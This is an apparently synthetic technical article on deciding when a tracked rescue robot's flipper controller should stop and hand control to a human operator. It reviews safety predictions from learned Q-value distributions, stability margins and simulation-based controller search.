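# Handing control of a tracked robot to a human operator when no action is judged safe on rough terrain

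## The robot, its flippers and the division of control

A tracked robot drives on continuous belts, as a bulldozer does. Rescue teams use these robots to look into places too dangerous for people, such as collapsed buildings, tunnels after a crash and sites with a chemical leak. Many have flippers, short motor-driven tracks that swing up or down to change the robot's shape. A remote human operator can set the flippers, or a computer program called the controller can set them from sensor readings. Sometimes the robot reaches ground where none of the flipper positions available to the controller counts as safe. One remedy is to stop the robot and ask the operator to set the flippers manually. How much work this gives the operator depends on the robot and on how much of it the operator was already controlling.

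### What the flippers do

Číhala, Sarga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* that tracks alone cannot climb an obstacle taller than their leading wheel. The belt can only push against the vertical face of such an obstacle. A flipper reaches up to the edge and gives the belt something to pull on.

*Autonomous flipper control for a tracked robot using 2D vertical laser scan* (Sedláček, 2012), a thesis from the Czech Technical University in Prague, describes a rescue robot of ordinary size. It is 60 cm wide, about 40 cm high, and nearly 70 cm long with the flippers folded, or 120 cm long with all four laid out on the ground. Others are far heavier, such as the Searcher robot in *Hybrid Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Terrain Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which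 weighs over 200 kg.

Sedláček draws the flipper movements for climbing a kerb in seven stages. On flat ground the flippers stay up, because they hamper turning when they touch the floor. At the kerb the front pair comes down to meet the edge, and the robot starts to climb. As the body tilts back, the rear pair comes down to keep it from toppling backwards. When the centre of mass passes the edge, the robot tips forward. The front flippers must already be underneath by then, or the front end slams down and may damage the equipment on board. The front pair then rises slowly until the body is level. Going down is roughly the reverse. In the scheme of Xu and colleagues, the rear flippers hold the body at a steady tilt while the front ones reach for the lower ground.

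The right flipper angle changes as the robot climbs a staircase. Halfway up, holding the flippers straight out helps because more of the track touches the steps and the robot slips less. Near the top, when the last step is under the middle of the robot, the same setting lets it fall forward. Sedláček found it hard to tell the two cases apart from the terrain profile in front of the robot, because they differ in where the body rests, which his laser scanner did not measure.

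Flippers also make the robot longer, which lets it cross wider gaps. A rigid robot with its weight in the middle can cross a deep gap only if its front end reaches the far side before its centre of mass leaves the near one, so the widest gap it can cross is about half its length. By this estimate, unfolding the flippers on Sedláček's robot raises the limit from about 35 cm to about 60 cm. Rouček, Pecka and colleagues (2021) write in *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* that their tracked robots can cross gaps larger than the robot itself. That seems possible only where the flippers can rest on something partway across.

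The last use of the flippers is to free a stuck robot. A robot can end up with its belly on a beam or a rock and its tracks turning without grip. Pushing all four flippers down lifts the body clear, and some controllers do this automatically whenever the robot has been commanded to move but is standing still.

### Six controls, and two ways to build the robot

*Acquisition of Flipper Motion in Step-Climbing of Tracked Robot Using Reinforcement Learning* (Eto and Yamakawa, 2022) counts six things to control: the left track, the right track and four flippers. *Manual, Semi or Fully Autonomous Flipper Control* (Číhala, Pecka and colleagues, 2025) also counts six, but lists them as speed, heading and four flipper angles. The two lists are equivalent because the robot drives straight when both tracks run at the same speed and turns when their speeds differ.

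Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements*, built a controller that sets both the position and the compliance of each flipper, which makes eight quantities for the flippers alone. Compliance here is a limit on the current a flipper's motor may use to hold its position. The lower the limit, the more easily the flipper gives way under load.

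Eight quantities are a lot to search through, but few of their combinations matter in practice. Pecka and colleagues observed that four left-right symmetric flipper shapes and two levels of compliance were enough for most terrain. They settled on five presets, called I-shape, V-shape, L-shape, soft U-shape and hard U-shape. The V-shape is for flat ground. Other groups have their own presets, and Xu and colleagues mention schemes with four, five and seven.

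A short list of preset configurations, each specifying the position of every flipper, makes the choice easier for both a program and a person. But when a controller rejects all five of its presets, some other configuration may still be safe. The five presets are all symmetrical, so none is suited to a rock under only one track. An operator could try an asymmetrical configuration if the controls allowed free adjustment of the four flipper angles, but not if the buttons only selected the same presets.

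Designs differ in which tracks drive the robot. A six-track robot has two main tracks for driving and steering, plus four flippers, usually small, that support it on rough ground. A four-track robot has no main tracks, so its four flippers, usually heavier, drive, steer and support it. According to the 2025 comparison by Číhala and colleagues, the four-track design is simpler, lighter and slightly more manoeuvrable. The six-track design is less likely to get stuck, they found, because a driven track touches the obstacle under the body, where a four-track robot has only a passive belly.

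This difference affects how far results carry from one robot to another. The manual for Sedláček's six-track robot forbids driving with the weight on the flippers alone, but a four-track robot always drives that way. A badly placed flipper takes away some of a six-track robot's support, and on a four-track robot it also reduces traction. Pecka and colleagues ran their system on a six-track robot. Číhala and colleagues used four-track robots in both of their papers, in 2025 partly because such robots are harder to control.

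### Sensors and the elevation map

The robot in the 2016 system carries two sorts of sensor, one of which senses its surroundings. The main sensor of this sort is a laser scanner, which measures distances by sending out pulses of light and timing their reflections. It measures in a single plane, so a motor turns it to sweep that plane through the surroundings. Each sweep takes three seconds. A robot moving at 0.4 metres per second, the speed Rouček and colleagues list for their tracked robots, would travel 1.2 metres in that time.

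The other sort measures the robot itself. *Touching without vision* (Šalanský, Kubelka and colleagues, 2016) describes the sensors on a robot from the same European project. An inertial unit measures the body's tilt forward and back (pitch) and side to side (roll), and encoders in the joints measure the flipper angles. The current in each motor gives an estimate of its torque, which serves as a crude sense of touch because a flipper pressing on something needs more current than one hanging in the air. The robot also has a camera with an all-round view and a jointed arm that can reach the ground up to about 50 cm away.

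The controller uses the laser data to build an elevation map, a grid of estimated ground heights around and under the robot. Pecka and colleagues first sort the laser points into 5 cm cubes. They then divide a strip 50 cm wide and 200 cm long around the robot into a hundred tiles of 10 cm by 10 cm, and take the mean height in each. The controller's only inputs are these heights, speed, tilt, flipper angles, compliance and motor currents.

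Many tiles may be empty because water reflects the laser beam away, smoke scatters it, and obstacles hide whatever is behind them. Sedláček found gaps in the laser data on wet and shiny surfaces and along the edges of stairs, where the tracks make contact. In dense smoke the camera and the laser both fail, and Šalanský and colleagues show a scan in which random reflections filled the space near the robot with noise. The operator then has no better information than the controller, because both depend on the same instruments.

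The robot's body blocks its scanner's view of the ground beneath it. Any heights the map has there come from earlier scans, taken from further back, which the software has shifted to follow the robot's estimated motion. An error in that estimate leaves a tile with a wrong height, which is harder to notice than a missing one.

### Who holds which controls

Under manual flipper control, the operator drives the robot and controls the flippers, either moving each one separately or choosing among presets. Xu and colleagues note that the operator has to watch the surroundings while handling acceleration, steering and flipper angles together. Under shared autonomy, the operator and the controller control different parts of the robot at the same time. Typically the operator controls speed and heading, and the controller moves the flippers. Under full autonomy, a program controls both the driving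 and the flippers.

Papers do not use these terms consistently. Pecka and colleagues call their method "autonomous control", yet their operator sets the speed and heading throughout, so it is shared autonomy in the sense used here. The 2025 comparison has a class of "fully autonomous" flipper control in which a person still drives; in its "semi-autonomous" method, the operator also switches the front flippers between two automatic behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flipper Control of Tracked Robots* (2023) is clearer about who drives. Its flipper controller assumes that either a human or a path-planning program controls the tracks, so the same software can be part of a shared or an autonomous system. In the 2026 experiments by Číhala and colleagues, a program drove and steered the robot at a constant forward speed, except in the manual runs used for reference.

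In a shared system, the operator's driving and the controller's flipper movements affect each other. Sedláček's controller did not check whether the flippers had reached the angles it commanded, so the operator had to drive slowly enough for them to catch up. Pecka and colleagues write that a controller often cannot plan flipper movements in advance, partly because it cannot predict where the operator will steer next.

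When the 2016 system hands control of the flippers to the operator, the operator is already driving the robot. They control its speed and heading both before it stops and afterwards. They know where the robot was going and have been following its progress through the same camera and map. Their job grows from two controls to at most six, or to two controls and a choice of preset. However, Pecka and colleagues automated the flippers so that operators could attend to the search rather than the machine, and an operator who has done so may know the route well but the last half-metre of rubble poorly.

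Taking over a whole robot is a different task. The best-documented cases come from the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams of robots searched mines, a power plant and caves for hidden objects. Under the contest rules, described in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), a single "Human Supervisor" managed all of a team's robots during a run. Rouček and colleagues entered wheeled, tracked, six-legged and flying robots. Their tracked robots had automatic flippers, but the supervisor also had to look after the rest of the fleet.

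Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, list what such a supervisor could do with a robot: steer it directly, give it waypoints, assign it tasks or priority areas while it otherwise runs autonomously, or leave it alone. Before choosing, the supervisor has to work out where the robot is and what state it is in. *CERBERUS* (2022), an account of the same team's earlier rounds, describes one takeover, in which a robot kept receiving commands to return home because of a software fault. From about minute 38 of the mission, the supervisor corrected it more and more often, and at minute 54 switched off its autonomous exploration and guided it by waypoints alone. That takeover concerned where the robot should go, whereas a flipper handover concerns how to get over one obstacle on a route the operator has already chosen, so evidence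 from fleet supervisors applies to it only in part.

### The chain from prediction to operator

The 2016 system grew out of European research on rescue robots. According to TRADR's *Mission* page, the project studied human-robot teams for disaster response, began in November 2013 and built on an earlier project, NIFTi, for which Sedláček had written his controller. The European Commission's CORDIS entry for TRADR, *Long-Term Human-Robot Teaming for Robot-Assisted Disaster Response*, lists an end date of December 2017 and €8.69 million in EU funding. The Prague group calls the flipper problem adaptive traversability, and Czech Technical University's *Adaptive traversability* page lists papers on it from 2014 and 2015. The first introduced the learned controller, and the second dealt with partly hidden obstacles.

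Martin Pecka, Karel Zimmermann, Michal Reinstein and Tomáš Svoboda added the safety check and the request for help in their 2016 paper. For each preset, the controller predicts the probability of a safe outcome and compares it with a fixed limit. If at least one preset passes, the controller picks the passing preset with the best expected result and the robot drives on. If none passes, the robot stops and its arm touches the ground to measure heights missing from the elevation map until a preset passes. The system asks the operator to set the flippers by hand only if no missing heights remain and still no preset passes.

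## Predicting whether a configuration is safe

A controller that only ranks configurations always picks one, even when all of them would tip the robot over. To detect that none is safe enough, it needs a number for each configuration that it can compare with a safety limit, or at least a yes-or-no prediction of its safety. Many flipper controllers output only an action, without such a prediction. Researchers have obtained these predictions from records of human driving, the geometry of the robot and the ground, and physics simulation.

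### Learning from a human driver

The 2016 system of Pecka and colleagues learns from examples recorded while a person manually drives the robot over obstacles. At regular intervals, software records the state x, which consists of the map heights and sensor readings that the controller takes as input, and the configuration c that the driver chose. Each recorded pair then receives a reward, which is a weighted sum of three parts: a human label for whether that configuration was permitted in that state, a penalty for steep pitch, and a penalty for rough motion, as measured by accelerometers.

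The reward at one moment can mislead, because a bad choice may do its damage later. Leaving the front flippers up near the top of a kerb costs nothing until the robot tips forward and slams down. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, therefore estimates a longer-run value q for each choice. This is the reward now plus the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less, on the assumption that the controller picks the best configuration at every later step. The calculation starts with q equal to the reward r and then repeats this update:

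new q = old q + α [ r + γ · max Q(c′, x′) − Q(c, x) ]

Here x′ is the next recorded state, and the maximum is taken over all configurations c′ available there. Q(c, x) is the mean of the q-values for configuration c in state x. The discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and the learning rate α sets how far each round moves the estimate. Both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose climbing onto a kerb gives a reward of −0.2 because the pitch is steep, but leads to a state whose best configuration has a value of 1. With γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, a current estimate of 0.2 rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.2 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.2) = 0.4 despite the negative reward.

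Ordinary Q-learning keeps only the mean, but Pecka and colleagues keep the whole distribution p(q | c, x), which gives the probability of each value of q for configuration c in state x. The distribution makes it easier to allow for missing terrain heights and to assess safety. For example, a configuration that always yields q = 0.5 has the same mean as one that yields 1 nine times in ten and −4 the tenth time, but the second sometimes goes badly wrong. The safety measure S is the total probability that q is zero or more, which is 1 for the first configuration and 0.9 for the second.

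The system stores the distributions in regression forests, one forest for each of the five presets. A forest is a collection of decision trees. Each branching point in a tree compares one feature of the state with a threshold, for example whether the ground in a certain tile is higher than 10 cm. The training program picks the feature and threshold that make the q-values on each side as uniform as possible, by minimising

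n₁ · var(q₁) + n₂ · var(q₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of samples in the two groups and var is the variance of their q-values. It goes on splitting until a group is too small or the tree too deep. The last group on each branch, called a leaf, keeps a histogram of its q-values. To make a prediction, the program sends the current state down every tree and averages the histograms in the leaves it reaches, giving more weight to leaves that were common in training.

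A leaf with 20 samples, 17 of them at zero or above, would by itself give S = 0.85. But with so few samples, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.64 to 0.95, so the true share could be well below a limit of 0.8. The forest also produces an estimate for ground unlike anything in its training data, because every state ends up in some leaf. And if the human drivers mostly chose well, the data contain few examples of unsafe configurations to learn from.

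Treating zero as the border between safe and unsafe raises a further difficulty. Pecka and colleagues note that this works only if the penalty for dangerous states is high enough and the discount factor γ is well below one. For example, suppose a permitted step earns 1, a forbidden step earns −1, and one forbidden step comes before a long run of permitted ones. With γ = 0.9, the later steps add 9, so the total is 8 and the dangerous choice looks safe. With γ = 0.3, they add only 0.43 and the total is −0.57. Raising the penalty to 10 would also bring the total below zero at γ = 0.9. S is therefore the probability that a weighted score is positive, and how closely it matches the probability of a safe outcome depends on how well the designers chose the penalty and discount factor.

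The update formula also uses the *mean* value of the next state, so S does not reflect the spread of outcomes further ahead. If a configuration leads to a state with a small chance of disaster, the formula uses the average of that state's outcomes, which may be well above zero.

Pecka and colleagues trained the forests in a laboratory on a staircase, a single wooden pallet 14 cm high, and a makeshift stair of three such pallets. They report a success rate of 97%, which is the share of states in which the controller's preferred configuration was one of those labelled as permitted. To calculate this rate, a person had to label all five configurations in every recorded state, whereas training needed a label only for the one the driver had used.

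This is a good result for choosing flipper positions, but it does not show whether S is accurate. The 97% measures agreement with human labels, not how often the robot crossed obstacles safely. It also scores only the controller's first choice, so a controller could reach 97% while giving S = 0.95 to configurations that fail a third of the time, as long as it ranked a permitted one higher. To test S, one would collect all the cases with a prediction near 0.8 and count how many turned out safe. That count matters more than the success rate for a system that stops and calls for help whenever S is too low.

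### Working out how the robot would come to rest

A geometric method needs no labelled drives. It calculates how the robot would rest on the mapped ground with its flippers at given angles, and then how close that pose is to tipping over. *Accurate Pose Prediction on Signed Distance Fields for Mobile Ground Robots* (Oehler and von Stryk, 2024) presents a fast way to calculate the pose. The method takes a map, a model of the robot's shape, its horizontal position, heading and flipper angles, and a rough guess of its height. It returns the exact height, roll and pitch, and the points where the robot touches the ground.

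The map is a signed distance field, a three-dimensional grid in which each cell holds the distance to the nearest surface, negative inside solid objects. An elevation map has only one height per tile, so it blurs vertical edges and cannot show one floor above another.

The program places sample points on the tracks and chassis of a virtual robot, then lets the robot fall in steps. At each step, it looks up the distance from every point to the nearest surface and lowers the robot by the smallest of these distances. The nearest surface may be a wall, but the ground is never closer than that surface, so the robot does not drop through the ground. The program repeats this until at least one point touches the ground and none lies below it.

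If the robot then touches the ground at a single point, the program rotates it around a horizontal axis through that point, towards the side where its weight lies. If it touches at two points, the program rotates it around the line between them. With three or more contacts, the outermost ones form the support polygon, the area on the ground within which the centre of mass must stay. The program checks the stability of each edge of this polygon. If any edge fails, it rotates the robot over the least stable one until another part touches the ground, then checks again. The pose is final when every edge passes.

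Oehler and von Stryk tested the method on recordings from an earlier study, in which a real tracked robot crossed two test courses while a motion-capture system measured its true pose. On average, the prediction was off by 3.11 cm and 3.91°. On the harder course, which consisted of boxes of different heights with slanted tops, the errors were 3.16 cm and 5.43°, compared with 6.71 cm and 11.13° for an earlier method that used an elevation map. The older method did equally well or slightly better on the easier course of continuous ramps, so the three-dimensional map helps mainly where there are many edges. A prediction took less than a millisecond on average, which leaves ample time to test five presets.

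The method assumes that the robot and the ground are both rigid and that the tracks do not slip. Rubble can violate both assumptions, and Oehler and von Stryk say that unstable ground needs more research. An average error of 5° also makes predictions unreliable near the tipping point, where one or two degrees may decide whether the robot tips over.

### Measuring how close that pose is to tipping

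Papadopoulos and Rey's force-angle stability margin is a common way to turn a pose into a number. Oehler (2018), in *Whole-Body Planning for Obstacle Traversal with Autonomous Mobile Ground Robots*, gives a full derivation. The robot can tip over any edge of its support polygon, and each edge i has its own margin:

βᵢ = θᵢ · dᵢ · fᵢ

If gravity is the only force, fᵢ is the component of the robot's weight perpendicular to the edge. The distance from the edge to the line along which this force acts is dᵢ. The angle θᵢ, in radians, is measured between the force and the shortest line from the centre of mass to the edge, and it becomes negative once the centre of mass has passed over the edge. The robot's overall margin β is the smallest of the βᵢ. The robot stands if β is positive and is tipping if β is negative.

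An example robot has a mass of 20 kg, so it weighs about 196 newtons. Its centre of mass is 20 cm above the tracks and 30 cm in front of their rear end. When it climbs a slope, it is most likely to tip over its rear edge. The table gives the margin against this on level ground, on a 30° slope, and on the same slope with the rear flippers laid out flat to move the edge back by 25 cm. The figures leave out the small shift in the centre of mass that the flippers cause.

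| Situation | θ | d | Margin over the rear edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground, rear flippers folded | 56.3° (0.983 rad) | 0.30 m | 58 |
| 30° slope, rear flippers folded | 26.3° (0.459 rad) | 0.16 m | 14 |
| 30° slope, rear flippers laid out | 40.0° (0.698 rad) | 0.38 m | 52 |

The slope reduces the margin by three quarters, and the flippers restore most of it. This robot would topple backwards at 56.3° with the flippers folded.

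The margin grows with the robot's weight, so a value of 14 may be poor for one robot and good for another. Norouzi (2014), in *Stable Path Planning for Reconfigurable Robots Over Uneven Terrains*, divides each margin by the robot's margin in its most stable posture on level ground, so that posture scores 1 there. On a 35° incline, a Packbot scored 0.227 over its rear edge with its arm folded back and its flippers flat, but only 0.042 with its arm and flippers upright, because the raised arm lifts the centre of mass.

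A planner can use a margin to decide when to stop. *Optimization-Based Planning for Autonomous Traversal of Obstacles with Mobile Ground Robots*, by Oehler, Kohlbrecher and von Stryk, describes a planner that searches for the best flipper and arm angles every 2 cm along a given path. It first adjusts the flippers to get a wide base and good track contact, then moves the arm to shift the weight. If the best posture it finds is still unstable, it stops, on the grounds that no safe crossing is possible. This is similar to the 2016 system finding that no preset passes, but this planner searches over continuous flipper angles and can also use the arm for balance.

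The same work shows that predicted margins can be far from the real ones. In simulation, a robot that could adjust only the front part of its tracks crossed a 14 cm cinder block. The plan predicted a margin of at least 1.78, but the lowest measured value was 0.02. On a double ramp, the predicted minimum was 0.63 and the measured minimum was 0.04. Oehler and colleagues attribute the differences to approximations in the map and in the predicted contacts. They add that this robot has to tip at the crest of a ramp because it has no rear flippers, and that such tipping is acceptable when it ends in a stable pose. A second robot, with movable flippers front and rear, stayed closer to its predicted margins on the ramp and the block, but on a plain step its lowest margin was 0.5 when the plan had predicted 1.04.

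The robot also climbed a real 18 cm step in a test. The margins published for that test are identical in all four figures to those for the simulated 15 cm step. That looks like a copying error, so the simulations are the better evidence here.

Planning took 54.6 seconds per metre on average on a laptop processor. The robot itself needed about 30 seconds to drive a metre.

### Allowing for uncertain contacts and centre of mass

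A positive margin means that the robot would stay upright if the map, the position estimate and the joint angles were all correct. Norouzi estimates how likely the margin is to be positive when they contain errors. The calculation takes 37 uncertain inputs: three for the robot's position and heading, two for the arm and flipper angles, and 32 for the heights of small sections of ground under the robot. Each has an assumed error, such as about 3° for the joint angles and up to 4 cm for the terrain heights at the camera's longest range of 5 m.

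A physics engine then places the robot on the ground many times with slightly different inputs. Each run gives new contact points, a new centre of mass and a new margin. Random sampling needed 1,000 runs per pose. Norouzi reduced this to 75 with the unscented transform, which picks a few input combinations that together reproduce the mean and spread of the errors. The two methods' results differed by about 3% on average.

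Norouzi calculates the "Safety Confidence", the probability that β is above zero, from the mean and variance of the margin, assuming a normal distribution. A mean of 0.4 with a variance of 0.05 gives 96.3%. A mean of 0.3 with a variance of 0.02 gives 98.3%, so the configuration with the smaller mean margin is safer. Using a fixed minimum margin would have reversed this ranking.

Norouzi also drove the Packbot over a 30° ramp and a set of 10 cm wooden steps. On the ramp, the margin stayed positive even at one standard deviation below its mean. On the steps, the robot tipped over twice, and someone had to catch it and put it back. At both moments the mean margin was still just above zero, so a check that used a single best estimate would have let the robot continue. The margin at one standard deviation below the mean was negative, so the probabilistic check would have flagged both falls, though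 two falls are a small sample.

Safety Confidence and S are both the probability that a quantity is above zero. The spread in S comes from differences between training samples and gaps in the map, while the spread in Safety Confidence comes from the sensor errors that the designer assumes. S also reflects human judgement and rough motion. Safety Confidence covers only tipping, so a robot that lands hard on its sensors without falling over would count as safe.

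Two of Norouzi's assumptions probably make the probability less reliable near the limit. The first is that the margin follows a normal distribution. It may not, because a robot on the edge of a step rests in one of two quite different poses, and a small error determines which. The second is that the height errors are independent, when a wrong position estimate can shift the estimated ground under the whole robot at once.

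### Searching for safe controllers in simulation

A program can simulate a whole drive and judge the controller that steered the flippers, rather than judge one configuration at a time. *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, 2016) takes this approach. Its algorithm, Constrained REPS, is a form of relative entropy policy search, which improves a controller by trying variations and gradually shifting towards the better ones.

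The task was to cross a single pallet. The robot drove forward at constant speed for 30 seconds, and the reward was the distance it covered. The controller had two inputs, the body's pitch and the ground height about 20 cm ahead. It used a linear formula with six parameters to convert these into one angle for the front pair of flippers and one for the rear pair. A simulator marked a run as unsafe if the robot toppled, hit the ground or the obstacle too hard, or struck something with a delicate part such as a sensor.

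Constrained REPS keeps a probability distribution p over the six parameters, written together as ω. In each round it draws about 150 controllers, simulates a run with each, and records the reward R and a verdict v, which is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. It then looks for a new distribution with a higher expected reward, under two main conditions. The new distribution must stay close to the old one, and it must satisfy

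Σ p(ω) · (1 − v(ω)) ≤ δ

The left side is the expected share of unsafe runs. As printed, the formula makes δ the maximum for that share, but in the text δ is the minimum share of *safe* runs. Most experiments set δ to 0.8, which under the text's definition allows at most 0.2 of the runs to be unsafe.

If the limits on joint angles are ignored, the solution weights each simulated controller in proportion to exp((R + λv)/η). Here η depends on how far the distribution may move in one round, and λ is a bonus for safety, which the algorithm raises until the safety constraint holds. The constraint applies to the average over the distribution rather than to each controller, so an unsafe controller can still outweigh a safe one if its reward is larger by more than λ.

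In practice, the mean safety of the simulated runs also fell short, staying below 0.8 most of the time. Pecka and colleagues explain that safe parameter values form a complicated region, which a bell-shaped distribution fits badly, so many new samples land outside it. A more flexible sampling method did better. Without the constraint, safety fell almost to zero within a few rounds. One unconstrained search reached a higher reward than any constrained one, because the fastest controllers let the robot hit the ground hard.

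For this reason, the program tests controllers in the simulator before any run on the real robot. It draws a controller, discards it if the simulated run is unsafe, and repeats this until it has ten safe ones. This check would have been necessary even if the target had been met exactly, because one draw in five could still have been unsafe.

The safety of the real robot therefore depends on the simulator, which has to be "cautious", meaning that it may reject a safe controller but must never accept an unsafe one. Pecka and colleagues suggest adding noise to the simulator's inputs and outputs, trying several values for anything uncertain, such as the grip between track and soil, and keeping the worst result. They assume that a simulator with carefully estimated weights and friction meets the requirement. That is plausible for a pallet on a laboratory floor, but loose rubble can behave in many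 more ways, and a simulator that assumed the worst case for everything might reject every controller.

The best controllers from simulation had a mean reward of 0.80 in simulation and 0.73 on the real robot and pallet. A second round of ten real runs raised the robot's mean reward to 0.85. In a further comparison of ten runs per controller, the robot's jolts were no more dangerous than with the group's earlier controller, which had needed a large hand-labelled dataset.

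A handover, though, needs a different verdict, because this one covers a controller's entire run over an obstacle that the simulator already contains. After training, the controller outputs two flipper angles but no estimate of how safe they are. To get a new verdict in the field, the robot would have to load its current map into the simulator and run each configuration there, as Norouzi's method does for a robot at rest.

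### What newer controllers and planners output

Later work has mostly focused on improving motion. Číhala and colleagues describe a controller by Pan and colleagues that learns a value for each of several small flipper movements. It is related to the 2016 method, but it predicts only a single average for each movement, so it can pick the best movement but can't estimate how often that movement fails.

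C-TRAC (2025) learns a compact description of the robot's contact with the ground from noisy laser data. It trains with soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network chooses actions while another estimates their long-run value. The reward includes a normalised energy stability margin, the height by which the centre of mass would have to rise before the robot tipped over its weakest edge. For the 20 kg robot above, with its flippers folded, this margin is 16 cm on level ground and 3.7 cm on the 30° slope. C-TRAC uses stability to shape its behaviour during training, but afterwards it outputs only flipper actions. The value network could in principle supply a warning, but its estimate is also an average.

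Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TiFA*, present a complete navigation system for rescue robots. A route planner finds a route through a large area, a local planner refines it near the robot, and a controller drives the robot along the refined path. They report that the local planner fully meets the safety requirements for manoeuvring on several typical kinds of difficult terrain, and that the route planner cuts planning time by 78.81% in large scenes. The system treats safety as a requirement on the path. The abstract lists paths and motion commands among the outputs but does not mention a probability that a configuration is safe.

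A simpler planner comes closer to what a handover requires. *A Planning Framework Based on Semantic Segmentation and Flipper Motions* (2025) treats the robot in side view as three connected rods (front flipper, chassis and rear flipper). For each pair of flipper angles, the planner looks for one contact point in front of the centre of mass and one behind it, solves for the body's height and pitch, and checks that no part of the robot is below the ground. This takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Among the poses that work, the planner chooses flipper angles that keep the pitch small and steady and the body near the average height of the ground. Where no pose works, it marks the spot as non-drivable and plans around it.

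A robot that could not plan around the spot could use that yes-or-no mark as a reason to call the operator. But the side view leaves out roll, so a rock under one track can tip the robot sideways in a pose that the planner accepts. Xu and colleagues also plan in side view. Their optimiser looks for a smooth movement that keeps the robot balanced throughout, but does not estimate how likely the movement is to succeed.

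These planners could be extended to give a probability. Norouzi needed 75 physics simulations for each pose, but Oehler and von Stryk's method predicts a pose in under a millisecond. At that speed, predicting 75 variations of each of five presets would take about 0.3 seconds, a tenth of the time the 2016 robot's laser scanner takes for one sweep. The probability would cover tipping, but not slipping tracks or ground that gives way.

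## Finding that no configuration is safe, and gathering missing data

When all five presets of the 2016 controller by Pecka and colleagues fall short of the safety limit, either the ground is too dangerous for any of them or the robot lacks the information to tell which one would work. In the second case, the robot may be able to gather the missing data with its arm.

### The safety measure and the safety limit

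For a configuration c in a state x, the safety measure is

S(c, x) = ∫₀^∞ p(q | c, x) dq

Here q is the long-run value of using c, and x contains only the inputs that the robot has managed to measure. The regression forest returns p as a histogram, so in practice the integral is the sum of the bars at or above zero. The controller may use c only if

S(c, x) > ε

where ε is the safety limit. Among the presets that pass, it picks the one with the highest mean q, which need not be the one with the highest S.

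Pecka and colleagues show a case where the map has gaps and the best preset has an S of about 0.5. No preset passes their illustrative limit of 0.8. The table gives invented values for a similar case.

| Preset | S | Mean q |
|---|---|---|
| I-shape | 0.31 | −0.40 |
| V-shape | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| L-shape | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Soft U-shape | 0.38 | −0.20 |
| Hard U-shape | 0.22 | −0.60 |

The robot has to stop at ε = 0.8, or at any other limit of 0.52 or more. At 0.5 only the L-shape passes, so the robot uses it. At 0.4 the V-shape also passes, and the controller switches to it because its mean is higher, even though it has an estimated 55% chance of ending badly. Lowering the limit therefore reduces stops, but it can also make the robot switch to a riskier preset.

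S does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. A preset that yields 0.2 nine times in ten and −4 the tenth time has S = 0.9 and passes a limit of 0.8, even though its mean is −0.22. The V-shape in the table is the opposite case, with a positive mean but a low S. This matters because the paper's conclusion describes tactile exploration as a remedy for situations in which every action has a negative *expected* reward. By that test the robot would drive on in the V-shape, whereas by the formula above, with ε = 0.8, it would stop.

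### When a negative value does not mean unsafe

The safety measure treats every q below zero as unsafe, but a dangerous choice can still have a q above zero, as in the earlier example where one forbidden step came before a long run of permitted ones.

The opposite error is also possible, because the reward includes penalties for steep pitch and rough motion as well as the human label. Suppose a permitted step adds 0.5, but the steepness of a staircase subtracts 0.4 and the jolting subtracts 0.3. The reward for each step is then −0.2, so the total stays negative all the way up. S would be close to zero for every preset, and the robot would stop on a staircase that it could climb. Touching the stairs with the arm would not help, because the error comes from how the reward terms are weighted.

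Pecka and colleagues write in their other 2016 paper, on safety constraints, that it is usually unclear how to choose such weights. They avoid needing weights there by judging safety separately in a simulator.

### Controllers that always pick something

The Prague group's controllers from 2014 and 2015 had no safety limit and used the configuration with the best expected reward, even when that reward was negative. Many newer controllers work the same way. Číhala and colleagues describe a learned state machine that switches among seven hand-made flipper shapes according to the elevation map. Pan's controller chooses movements based on the body's pitch and the average ground height in a few segments ahead of, below and behind the robot. Its reward favours smooth pitch and penalises getting stuck.

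A controller that picks the action with the highest value will always pick one, even when every value is low. If three movements have values of −5.0, −5.1 and −7.0, it takes the first, just as it would if the values were 5.0, 4.9 and 3.0.

Choosing the best option requires only a correct ranking, but applying a safety limit also requires accurate probabilities, which the forests' 97% success rate does not demonstrate. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) measured the two separately for a model that predicts collisions in simulated manipulation tasks, trained with and without a term that rewards accurate probabilities. The model ranked risky cases above safe ones about equally well either way, scoring 0.88 with the term and 0.87 without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average gap between predicted and observed collision rates was 0.04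 with the term and 0.14 without. An error of 0.14 could turn a true probability of 0.75 into a predicted 0.89, which passes a limit of 0.8.

Zhong and colleagues also have an explicit rule for when no action is admissible. A fixed set of geometric and physical checks determines which actions are admissible, and the learned model only ranks those that pass. If none pass, the robot stops and backs up to the last state in which some action was admissible. If that fails, it searches again among a larger number of candidates. If that search also fails, it requests a human takeover. The 2016 flipper controller has only five presets and no step that widens the search if none of them passes.

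### Dangerous ground and missing information

An S of 0.5 can arise in two ways. The robot may have a complete map of a pile of wet boulders, and the L-shape works on such boulders about half the time. Further measurement then leaves S unchanged. Or one tile in front of the tracks may be hidden, and the L-shape works if there is a block on it and fails otherwise. Touching that tile once then moves S close to 0 or 1.

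Work on other robots distinguishes unfamiliar terrain from poor terrain. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) calls them "related but distinct" and stores them in separate layers of the map. A common way to measure both is to train several models on the same task and compare their predictions. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026) does this with small neural networks that each predict a mean and a variance for a robot's traction. If all the networks predict a mean of 0.5 with a large variance, the terrain itself is unpredictable. If one predicts 0.1, another 0.5 and a third 0.9, each with a small variance, they were probably trained on too little terrain of that kind.

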